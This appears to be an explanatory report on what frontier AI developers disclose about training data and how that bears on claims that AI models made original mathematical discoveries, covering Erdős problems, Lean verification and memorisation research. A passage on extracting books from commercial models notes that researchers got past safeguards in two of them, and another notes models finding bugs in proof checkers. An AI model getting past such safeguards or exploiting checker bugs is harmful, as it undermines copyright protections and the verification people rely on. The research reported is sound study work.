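# Training data transparency at frontier AI developers and claims of original discovery

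## What goes into a frontier model and what a claim of discovery says

Training data is everything that developers use to adjust an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and describe their training data only in outline. Both companies have begun to announce solutions to famous open problems in mathematics and present them as original discoveries. Whether a discovery is original depends partly on what was in the model's training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. Training data transparency concerns how much of this data developers disclose, to whom, and in what detail.

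By December 2026, AI systems were settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns against haste in applying AI to mathematics but acknowledges that AI has become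 "remarkably good at proving theorems". All three results are correct, but people disagree about where the ideas came from and who should get the credit.

### The kinds of training data

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token more likely. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top, open-ended range on a standard European form. Part of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and part from OpenAI's own crawler, which visited academic, research and patent repositories among other sites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training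 Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with "math sites" and physical texts that the company acquired. Both corpora probably contain a good share of published mathematics, though neither company lists individual papers.

Training data also includes licensed and private collections. Anthropic reports commercial licences with rightsholders. Asked about such licences on the form, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than yes or no, and explained that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives. Both companies also obtained private datasets from third parties, which Anthropic describes as "covering diverse domains and content types". A mathematician cannot tell from that description whether the datasets include a particular publisher's archive.

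User data consists of the prompts, files and conversations that people enter into AI products. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, subject to their settings. By default it does not train on what enterprise customers enter, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Anthropic may use chats and coding sessions when users allow it or when they send feedback such as a thumbs-up. It may also use data from its own employees' work with unreleased models. Developers often de-identify data by removing names and other identifying details. This gives research drafts limited protection, because an unfinished proof remains in the data after its author's name is removed.

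Developers also pay specialists to write problems, solutions, grading guides and worked reasoning. They use older models to write training material for newer ones, which is known as synthetic data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models that it does not name to produce synthetic data, including examples of reasoning and coding. Synthetic data makes provenance (the record of where data or an idea came from) harder to follow, because a synthetic example can contain something the older model learned from its own training data. Tracing an idea in GPT-6 Astra, for example, might mean looking into the training of GPT-5.4.

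Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a calculation with a known result or a piece of software that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the kind of reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this process in general terms, including how models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but does not list the problems. The graded attempts, like expert-written data, become part of the post-training data, the smaller body of material that shapes a model after pretraining.

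Reinforcement learning complicates questions of originality. A model can learn from its own successful attempts, and so pick up a technique that no human document contains. But if the grader compares answers with an answer key, somebody already knew the answer, whereas a proof checker can grade a proof even if no one knew the answer beforehand.

### What a model reads while it works

Training makes lasting changes to a model's parameters. A model also uses its context, the text available to it during a task, which can include the user's prompt, a paper it finds with a search tool, and the output of a program it has run. This text does not change the parameters.

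The Navier–Stokes proof was produced by agents, which are copies of a model working in parallel, each able to use tools. They could read a cached version of the internet and one another's messages, of which they sent 2.7 million on that problem. OpenAI also had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and passed these on to other groups. An idea that a model gets this way is no newer than one it gets through training. But the transcript (the full log of prompts, outputs and tool use) can record that a model opened a paper, while it may contain no sign that the model absorbed the same paper in pretraining.

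The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, nothing was added to a model's training data. A model cannot have learned in training from a paper that appeared after its cutoff, but one model can have several such dates, which makes it harder to use them to test originality. OpenAI's web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026, but the company gives 6 August as the latest collection date for some of its data, less than a month before the model's release. Anthropic describes datasets with "varying publication and cut-off dates", some reaching into July 2026, the month Claude Opus 5 came out. An idea first written down in June 2026 would therefore be too late for OpenAI's crawl but could still have entered the training data through another dataset.

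The Navier–Stokes model is a harder case. OpenAI had been training it since 28 August, was still training it when the agents started work, and switched them to a further trained version while they were working. The announcement doesn't give the model's cutoff or the date of the cached internet, and an outsider would need both to tell which papers the model could not have accessed.

### What a formal proof settles

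*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking. Lean is the language and proof checker behind most of the results of 2026, and Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems built by its users. Lean's kernel, the small program at its centre, has to accept every step of a proof.

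"Checked in Lean" can still mean less than it appears to. Kevin Buzzard, who works on formalisation at Imperial College London, set out four tests in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the theorem, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must not exploit a bug in the checker. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, goes through all four for Alpöge's 17 million lines of code. Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the library, two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The last test matters because AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. This led Joachim Breitner to build a checker that comes with its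 own proof of soundness, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with some Lean code. In a passage that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, Buzzard counted around 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, whose code does not state the paper's main result. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard points out that OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the conjecture itself.

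Even a proof that passes all four tests may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in the Lean proof it returned, so Lean accepted an argument that the human text did not contain. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, including an estimate that needs control of four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the code. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong, and Lei and Ren (2026) have since given a self-contained proof of the result in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. Because Lean certifies the theorem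 rather than the written argument, a single announcement can contain two arguments for the same theorem, and the ideas in them may have different origins.

A formal proof also does not have to be new. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Buzzard explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the formal version follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. Lean accepts it on the same terms as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the check does not involve when an idea arose or who had it.

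### The claims inside an announcement

When a developer announces a discovery, it usually claims that the result is correct, that the problem was open, that nobody had the key idea before, and that the model found the solution with little human help. A properly done Lean check establishes the first claim, but the other three need other kinds of evidence.

To call a problem open is to claim that the public record contains no solution to it. This is easy to confirm for a Millennium Prize problem, because the Clay Mathematics Institute keeps a list and the whole field follows it. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of an earlier batch of results, describes each result as settling or advancing a "long-standing open problem". Specialists can check whether those problems were open by searching the literature, though for a less famous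 problem they may miss a solution that someone published under another name.

An open problem can also have most of its solution in print. For example, Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that the AI work on Navier–Stokes relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and that the remaining step was to make it work with a smooth external force. With smaller results, the originality of the whole solution can be in doubt. After OpenAI and the company Harmonic said in January 2026 that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot. When Claude produced a new result on the Riemann zeta function in August, two Anthropic mathematicians examined how it related to prior work while another employee worked with Claude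 on the Lean version. Separating these tasks is good practice, but the mathematicians could compare the result only with work they could find, which excludes unpublished work. Of the four claims, the one about the key idea depends most on what was in the training data.

The amount of human help varies widely. OpenAI's staff prepared the August manuscripts with the model's assistance, and the company states that its system generated the mathematical arguments. For Navier–Stokes, people chose which versions of the problem to assign, moved agents over from other problems, and put the solution of a related problem into their prompts. Alpöge was more involved. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and steered the work towards another in which two ideas might combine, and he says that Claude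 made a decisive suggestion near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts those months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release, where most results came from a single prompt.

Transcripts would settle much of this. For the August results, OpenAI released the model's own account of how it reached each proof. Willison (2026) called that a decent level of transparency but wanted the prompts, and said OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Solving ten problems out of twelve would be evidence of a very different ability from solving ten out of a thousand.

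### Why origin matters

Mathematicians build careers on priority, the credit for establishing a result first, and hiring committees and prize juries rely on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on problems close to Navier–Stokes, announced their results about twelve hours before OpenAI published its proof. In the announcement, which Quanta Magazine quoted, he wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the earlier work. Few people whose ideas appear in a model's output will have such a prominent advocate. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, lists missing attribution among AI's risks, according to the summary in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The title of Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts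 say* indicates that some mathematicians make a much stronger complaint about the August results.

Where the idea for a proof came from also affects what the result shows about the model. Arul Shankar, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who reviewed the unit distance result, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. If the central idea was already in the training data, the same proof is instead evidence that the model can find the right idea among trillions of tokens and carry it through. That ability is also impressive and very useful, but it is a weaker reason to expect the model to solve a problem when nobody has had the key idea yet.

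Researchers also have to decide whether to use these tools on unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. In a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster said he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. Axios asked whether AI companies are now competing with their own customers. A mathematician has good reason to ask a model to look for the gap in a half-finished proof, but needs to know beforehand whether the company could train its next model on the draft.

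## What it means for an AI result to be new

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished two ways an idea can be new. It is psychologically new if the person who has it never had it before, even if others did, and historically new if nobody had it before. A child who notices unaided that adding consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, has a psychologically new idea, though the ancient Greeks already knew it. For people, a historically new idea is always psychologically new as well.

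That rule can fail for an AI model, because outsiders have to judge history by the public record. Suppose a mathematician types an unpublished lemma into a chatbot and the developer trains its next model on the conversation. If the new model then produces the lemma, no journal or preprint will contain it, but the model will have had it from its training data. Arguments about AI discoveries therefore need finer distinctions than Boden's. The word "new" tends to run together five different claims:

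| Claim | What it means | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| New to the literature | No earlier public work contains the result | A thorough literature search |
| New to the model | Neither the training data nor anything the model read while working contained the result, even in other words | The training data and the transcript |
| New in method | The proof uses an argument, or a combination of arguments, that nobody had brought to the problem | Specialists who know the earlier attempts |
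| Independently found | Somebody had already published the result, but the model worked it out without drawing on that work | The training data and the transcript, or dates that rule the earlier work out |
| Properly credited | The write-up names the earlier work on which the result depends | The write-up and the literature |

The table includes credit to earlier work, which is a property of the write-up rather than the idea, because many complaints that an AI result is not new turn out to be about credit.

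### The Erdős problems in October 2025

Thomas Bloom launched erdosproblems.com in 2023 to catalogue the conjectures that Paul Erdős left behind. By early 2026 it tracked 1,179 problems and classed 41% of them as solved. Some of the rest may also have been solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

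In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to have stayed open for so long. He used to search Google for a reference to such problems, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he then contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, and that they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

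Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found" solutions. The word can refer to solutions located in existing work or solutions worked out independently, and the post sounded like a claim that GPT-5 had worked them out. When OpenAI announced its unit distance result the following May, eWeek recalled that the company had faced a backlash over the post, which has since disappeared. Futurism's *Do the Math* concluded that ChatGPT had only copied "someone else's homework".

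That verdict is harsh on the model. Nothing in its answer to Sawhney was new, but it identified the source of the solution, as proper credit requires. People at OpenAI lost that attribution later, when they presented a successful literature search as a breakthrough.

Searching the literature remained the main use of AI on Erdős problems for some months. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 of them to solved, and Scientific American attributed most of these to better searching. In at least two cases, though, a model had constructed a valid proof for a previously unsolved problem with little human input.

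### Aletheia and the 700 conjectures

Google DeepMind ran a more systematic trial from 2 to 9 December 2025, giving all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's site to Aletheia, a mathematics agent it had built on Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia's verifier, which checks proposed proofs in ordinary language for mistakes, accepted 212 answers. Human mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and judged 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose, often because Aletheia had misread a technical term or because the published wording was faulty. The other 13 addressed the intended question.

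Finding out whether the 13 answers were new took the team longer than any other step, including checking the proofs. The number of apparently new solutions was once nine, and it kept falling as the search went on. An earlier version of the paper reports five new solutions and eight already in the literature. The version of 5 February 2026 reports four and nine. Every reduction happened because the team found earlier work, not because of a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

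Erdős-935, the problem that moved between the two versions, concerns the powerful part of a number, meaning the part made up of primes that divide the number at least twice. One of Erdős's questions was about the product of three or more consecutive whole numbers starting at n. He asked whether the powerful part of that product, divided by n², can become as large as one likes. Aletheia used the equation x² − 8y² = 1. Each solution gives two neighbouring numbers, 8y² and x², whose prime factors all repeat, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. Aletheia then showed that for some of these pairs the next number is divisible by the square of a very large prime, which is enough to answer yes.

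After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, twelve days before the run started, in a comment on a nearly identical question, Erdős-367. The team searched Aletheia's logs and confirmed that it had not opened that page, and the comment was posted after the base model's knowledge cutoff. So Aletheia did not get the construction from van Doorn, and the team reclassified its answer as an independent rediscovery. But Feng and colleagues say the argument is well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, so an older text with the same standard steps could easily have been in the training data.

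### One kind of novelty without another

Other Erdős problems show that some of the five claims can be true of a result when others are not. GPT-5.2 Pro solved problems 401, 728 and 729, and as of February 2026 nobody had found earlier solutions. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who helped produce these results, stresses that the arguments closely follow human ones and appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The results were new to the literature, but their methods were not. For Erdős-281, a search after the announcement found an older published solution, but the AI's proof was different, so the method may have been new even though the theorem was not.

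A new result can also rely on a wrongly credited theorem. Erdős-652 follows almost immediately from a known theorem about points and curves, which Aletheia attributed to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir. Feng and colleagues could not find such a theorem from 1992, but they found a similar one, with different exponents, in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians and corrected the proof accordingly.

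On Erdős-333, by contrast, Aletheia went through an argument that was already in print and cited it in its last line. The answer turned out to follow from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman had published before Erdős posed the problem. Meanwhile, people on social media had briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for "solving" it.

A better example of a new method came in April 2026, when Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős-1196. The problem, from 1966, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had worked on the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT kept to the original formulation, but according to the mathematician Terence Tao, its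 solution implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University compared the solution to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

Castelvecchi adds that AI systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature, including in some of Price's other solutions. Specialists could tell rehashed techniques from new ones without seeing any training data, because they knew what people had tried on each problem. They are less able to tell whether someone had used the same technique in a distant field, because the model's training data may include work from that field that they have not read.

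Even a perfect literature search could not establish that a result is new in Boden's historical sense. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people discovered all the seemingly new solutions years ago but did not consider them important enough to publish. The team judges that none of Aletheia's four solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. The most substantial, Erdős-1051, shows that a certain kind of infinite sum is always irrational. Its proof uses a classical idea, but the team could not trace it to any particular human argument. Aletheia, Gemini Deep Think and human mathematicians later generalised the result into a full paper.

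### "Subconscious plagiarism"

The team worried most about solutions that Aletheia seemed to have worked out for itself but that were already in print. One example was its solution to Erdős-397, a problem about central binomial coefficients, the numbers of ways to choose m things from 2m. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of different coefficients to equal a product of others. Aletheia found an infinite family of such equations. In the simplest, the coefficients for m = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for m = 2, 6 and 49. GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system later found the same family. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

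When two AI systems reach the same answer and both developers trained on the same forum, the agreement could equally be evidence of a common source or evidence that the answer can be derived from scratch.

The suspicion is stronger for Erdős-1089. The problem asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them, and how that number grows with d. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked. Aletheia's log has no record of it opening that paper, but it contains many references to the sequel, and the solution explicitly takes one of its two bounds from the sequel. Feng and colleagues classified the result as independent rediscovery because they define that category by what is in the logs. They nevertheless describe it as "a very likely case" of what they call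 subconscious plagiarism, in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source.

The word "subconscious" is a metaphor and need not imply anything about a model's inner life. A mathematician who half remembers a lecture may sincerely present its main idea as their own. Similarly, a model may produce an idea from its training without any sign in the log that the idea was borrowed. The team could search for papers that Aletheia had opened, but says it could not have detected leakage from pretraining or post-training. Several members of the team work for Google DeepMind, which trained the model, so this limitation is reported partly by the developer's own staff.

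Independently rediscovering a known result may reveal a good deal about a model's ability without giving its developer any claim to priority. Feng and colleagues separated the solutions Aletheia rediscovered from those it looked up, because deriving a proof is stronger evidence of what a model can do. They also say that all the credit for the rediscovered solutions should go to the original authors.

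### The ten Astra results

The Erdős solutions were mostly minor, and few careers depended on who had found them first. Being first mattered more for the ten results that OpenAI announced at the start of August 2026, which addressed some of the best-known problems in their fields. An internal version of its model Astra produced them at a token cost of about $2,000. In the original wording of its announcement, OpenAI said that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

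Specialists objected within days. One result improves the upper limit on how tightly equal balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the manuscript presented this argument as original. He accused OpenAI of disregarding other people's work "in a deliberate way", and said the pattern seemed systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

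*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a statement on Yeshiva University's website, reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the names of two sphere-packing researchers and a standard tool of analysis, returned the 2016 paper as the first result. An hour later, the first result was OpenAI's own manuscript. The test slightly overstates how easy the paper was to find, since whoever ran it knew which paper should come up. The statement suggests that either OpenAI was careless about citations or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company could no longer find the right ones. Its author would like to believe the second explanation. But people at OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts, and they could have run the search regardless of what the model could recall.

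The complaint about the non-sofic group is different. A group, in mathematics, is a set of objects with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite piece of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. The idea goes back to Mikhail Gromov in 1999, and for more than twenty-five years nobody had found a group that was not sofic. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, explains how the proof depends on two earlier theorems:

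- Kun showed in 2016 that when finite networks approximate a group with a certain rigidity property, they break up, after a negligible change, into separate expanders, which are networks whose parts are all well connected to one another.
- Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology showed in 2019 that a good enough approximation on a single expander imposes strong conditions on any group that commutes with the rigid one.

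The missing step was getting from Kun's many expanders to the single one that the Kun–Thom theorem needs. Astra developed a way to match the separate pieces and extract one suitable expander from them. It then chose a group that violates the conditions, which leads to a contradiction, so the group is not sofic.

Scientific American lists this proof, along with the sphere-packing one, as using recent ideas without properly citing them. The manuscript seems to have cited them better than that, since according to the Rényi Institute it names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as the two principal inputs to this part of the proof. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, says that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly. He blames the company's "big PR machine" for an announcement that ignored the two papers, which he thinks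 show that people had not reached a stalemate. OpenAI replaced the sentence with the milder description of the problems as long-standing and open, though it could have replied that a theorem that makes a solution possible is not yet progress on "the main result".

A third result builds even more directly on earlier work. Henry Yuen, a theoretical computer scientist, spent a couple of years in graduate school on quantum parallel repetition. This area concerns games that two players who share entangled particles cannot be sure of winning, and how fast their chance of winning every copy shrinks as they play more copies at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that this chance shrinks at least polynomially, but he left open whether it shrinks exponentially. Astra proved that it does. In comments that thezvi collected in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen said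 he was gratified that the proof "starts from where my paper left off". He added that it overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know collectively.

Yuen had no quarrel with the citations, but the write-up disappointed him. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he complains that it has pages of routine preliminaries but introduces the crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. This makes the result's originality harder to judge, because readers have to work out for themselves which step is new.

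In an informal experiment, Levent Alpöge gave the problems behind the ten results to Anthropic's model Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and within 24 hours had solutions to five. Fable and Astra found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, Ehrhart's volume conjecture. If Astra had been reciting hidden solutions from common public sources, one might have expected more of the arguments to match, so the experiment is some evidence against simple copying, at least for these five problems. It does not address Miller's complaint or Fournier-Facio's, because neither the sphere-packing problem nor the non-sofic group was among the five.

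OpenAI told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It also said it would make small updates to the paper. Nobody in the dispute had said the proofs were wrong, so taking responsibility for correctness did not address the charge. The standards for human mathematicians do cover references. Huxiu's *OpenAI，在制造“数学基础危机”吗* (2026) quotes a passage of the Leiden Declaration that makes human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations.

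In OpenAI's favour, human authors also leave out references, and the usual remedy is a corrected version. A finding of misconduct normally requires intent or recklessness. The public evidence shows a missing citation that a simple search would have found, and an announcement that overstated how stuck the fields were. That is poor scholarship for a company with OpenAI's resources, but it does not prove that anyone deliberately left out a source.

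A further question is whether the ideas were new to the model. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom later raised this question about the non-sofic group, asking whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the result.

### Recombination and the duty to cite

A defender of OpenAI can say that all mathematics recombines earlier ideas. Kun and Thom's paper built on an earlier one by Kun, which built on Gromov's definition. If a proof is unoriginal because its ingredients were already published, hardly any human theorem is original. Nobody has a good account of what human originality adds, either. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Castelvecchi that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math", and that it is unclear whether people have some "secret sauce".

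This is a convincing defence of the results' novelty. Kun and Thom's theorem had been in print for seven years, and nobody had published a way to connect it with Kun's earlier one. Thom himself called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". The people whose work Astra had used or who had criticised the announcement soon built on the result. MathWorld lists a paper by Fournier-Facio on 14 August about another kind of non-sofic group, and one by Kun and Thom on 20 August. They would have had little reason to do so if the construction had restated what they already knew.

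The same argument does not excuse a missing citation. Human mathematicians recombine ideas too, and their colleagues expect them to name the ideas they used, partly as a courtesy and partly so that readers can tell what is new. Because the non-sofic manuscript names its two inputs, a reader can see that Astra's contribution is the matching of the expanders. A reader of the original sphere-packing manuscript would have credited Astra with Miller's argument as well, and overestimated what the model had done.

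People sometimes miss earlier work, and their colleagues forgive them if they plausibly did not know of it. The Bannais answered a question of Erdős's without knowing it, and Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Erdős-707 decades before Erdős posed the problem. But Feng and colleagues have very rarely seen a human result turn out to be redundant in the way that so many AI solutions to Erdős problems have. They suspect this is partly because the AI solutions are simple and would attract no attention if they came from a person.

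Ignorance of earlier work is a much harder excuse to assess for a model than for a person. Melanie Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined OpenAI's unit distance proof in May, noticed very similar ideas in the literature that the proof did not credit. A person who knew those results and did not credit them would be committing "professional malpractice", she said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. To find out what a person knew, an investigator could ask what they had read, look at their notes and talk to their co-authors. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to look in the training data, which only the developer can do.

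A developer can cite prior work properly without establishing whether its model was trained on it. Its staff can search the literature for each idea in a proof and cite what they find. Feng and colleagues argue that mathematics papers should always have human authors because only people can answer for the correctness of attributions. OpenAI has moved some way towards proper citation. In September 2026 it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group of that name on how to review and communicate its results. When it released the October papers in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published protocols for revisions and citations and committed to better citations in future.

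The amount of checking to be done has grown faster than these arrangements. Looking for earlier sources was the slowest part of a DeepMind project that ended with 13 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. For the others, an outsider cannot even begin the kind of check that Feng and colleagues made on Erdős-935, when they searched the logs to see whether the model had opened van Doorn's page.

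## How existing ideas can reach a model's output

A log like Aletheia's covers only what a model reads while it works. An existing idea can also come from the training data, verbatim or paraphrased. The model may assemble it from two or three published parts, or the person writing the prompt may reveal it there. These routes leave different traces, and outsiders can see only some of those traces.

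### Word-for-word recall

If a passage occurs often enough in the pretraining corpus, a model can learn to predict every token of it and so reproduce it. Repetition is one of the clearest predictors of this kind of memorisation, according to *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026). Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown by 2021 that targeted prompts could extract verbatim training examples from a language model. In the test that became standard, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

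In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial systems a short opening passage from a book and measured how much of the rest each would produce. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They counted only long stretches of nearly identical text, so short phrases that matched by chance did not affect the score. In the best run for each system on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Claude produced 95.8% of the book, Gemini 76.8%, Grok 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4%. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers first had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1.

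These figures are extreme cases. The team mainly picked books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised by an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and most of its experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between systems, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are also now several generations old. The results do show that a commercial model can hold nearly a whole book in its parameters even though its developer has tried to stop it from reciting one.

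Researchers can measure memorisation more directly in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because they can see the probability the model gives each token of a passage without waiting for the model to produce it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this method and reports that, for some books, Llama 3 and its successors had memorised about ten times as much as the researchers' own worst-case estimate.

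Models recall most documents far less well. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a test of TildeOpen, a model for European languages. Its developers gave the model half of each of 965 documents from the last part of its training data and compared its continuations with the originals. On average, the wording was different. One exception was an Estonian medical text, which the model partly recalled. That text occurred three times in the Estonian part of the corpus and twice in a collection of parallel translations, and the corpus also contained versions of it in other languages.

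Thousands of web pages repeat a famous theorem, as they do *Harry Potter*. A lemma that appears in a single preprint is more like TildeOpen's typical document. Even if a model learned the lemma from that preprint, its proof would probably use different sentences, so the absence of copied text is weak evidence that an idea is original.

When a model recites a source, anyone who has access to the source can recognise it, often with a web search. If the source is private, such as a user's chat or a solution the developer paid an expert to write, only its owner and the developer can notice.

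### The same idea in other words

A model can also reproduce an idea without its original wording. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that the training data may contain a supposed discovery "in different formulations or languages", which would make it hard to find even for someone with full access to the data. He expects a model trained on research papers to reproduce their ideas and proofs, often rephrased and without attribution. This expectation is an extrapolation from studies of copied text, and testing it requires a way to tell whether two differently worded texts contain the same idea.

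Computer code offers one, because a researcher can run two programs and see whether they do the same thing. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, took functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from the training data of four open models. They kept those with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, that the original programmer might reasonably want to protect. Each model saw the function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and had to write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original function x and the model's version x* on about ten different inputs and calculated

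S(x, x*) = (number of inputs on which x and x* behave identically) / (number of inputs).

Behaving identically includes returning the same values, raising the same errors and writing the same files. Meeus and colleagues count a function as functionally memorised if it meets three conditions:

- S is at least 0.8, so the two versions do nearly the same thing.
- The text overlap is low, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of how many short token sequences two texts share.
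- A reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model that has not been through the training stage in question, scores below 0.8 on the same task.

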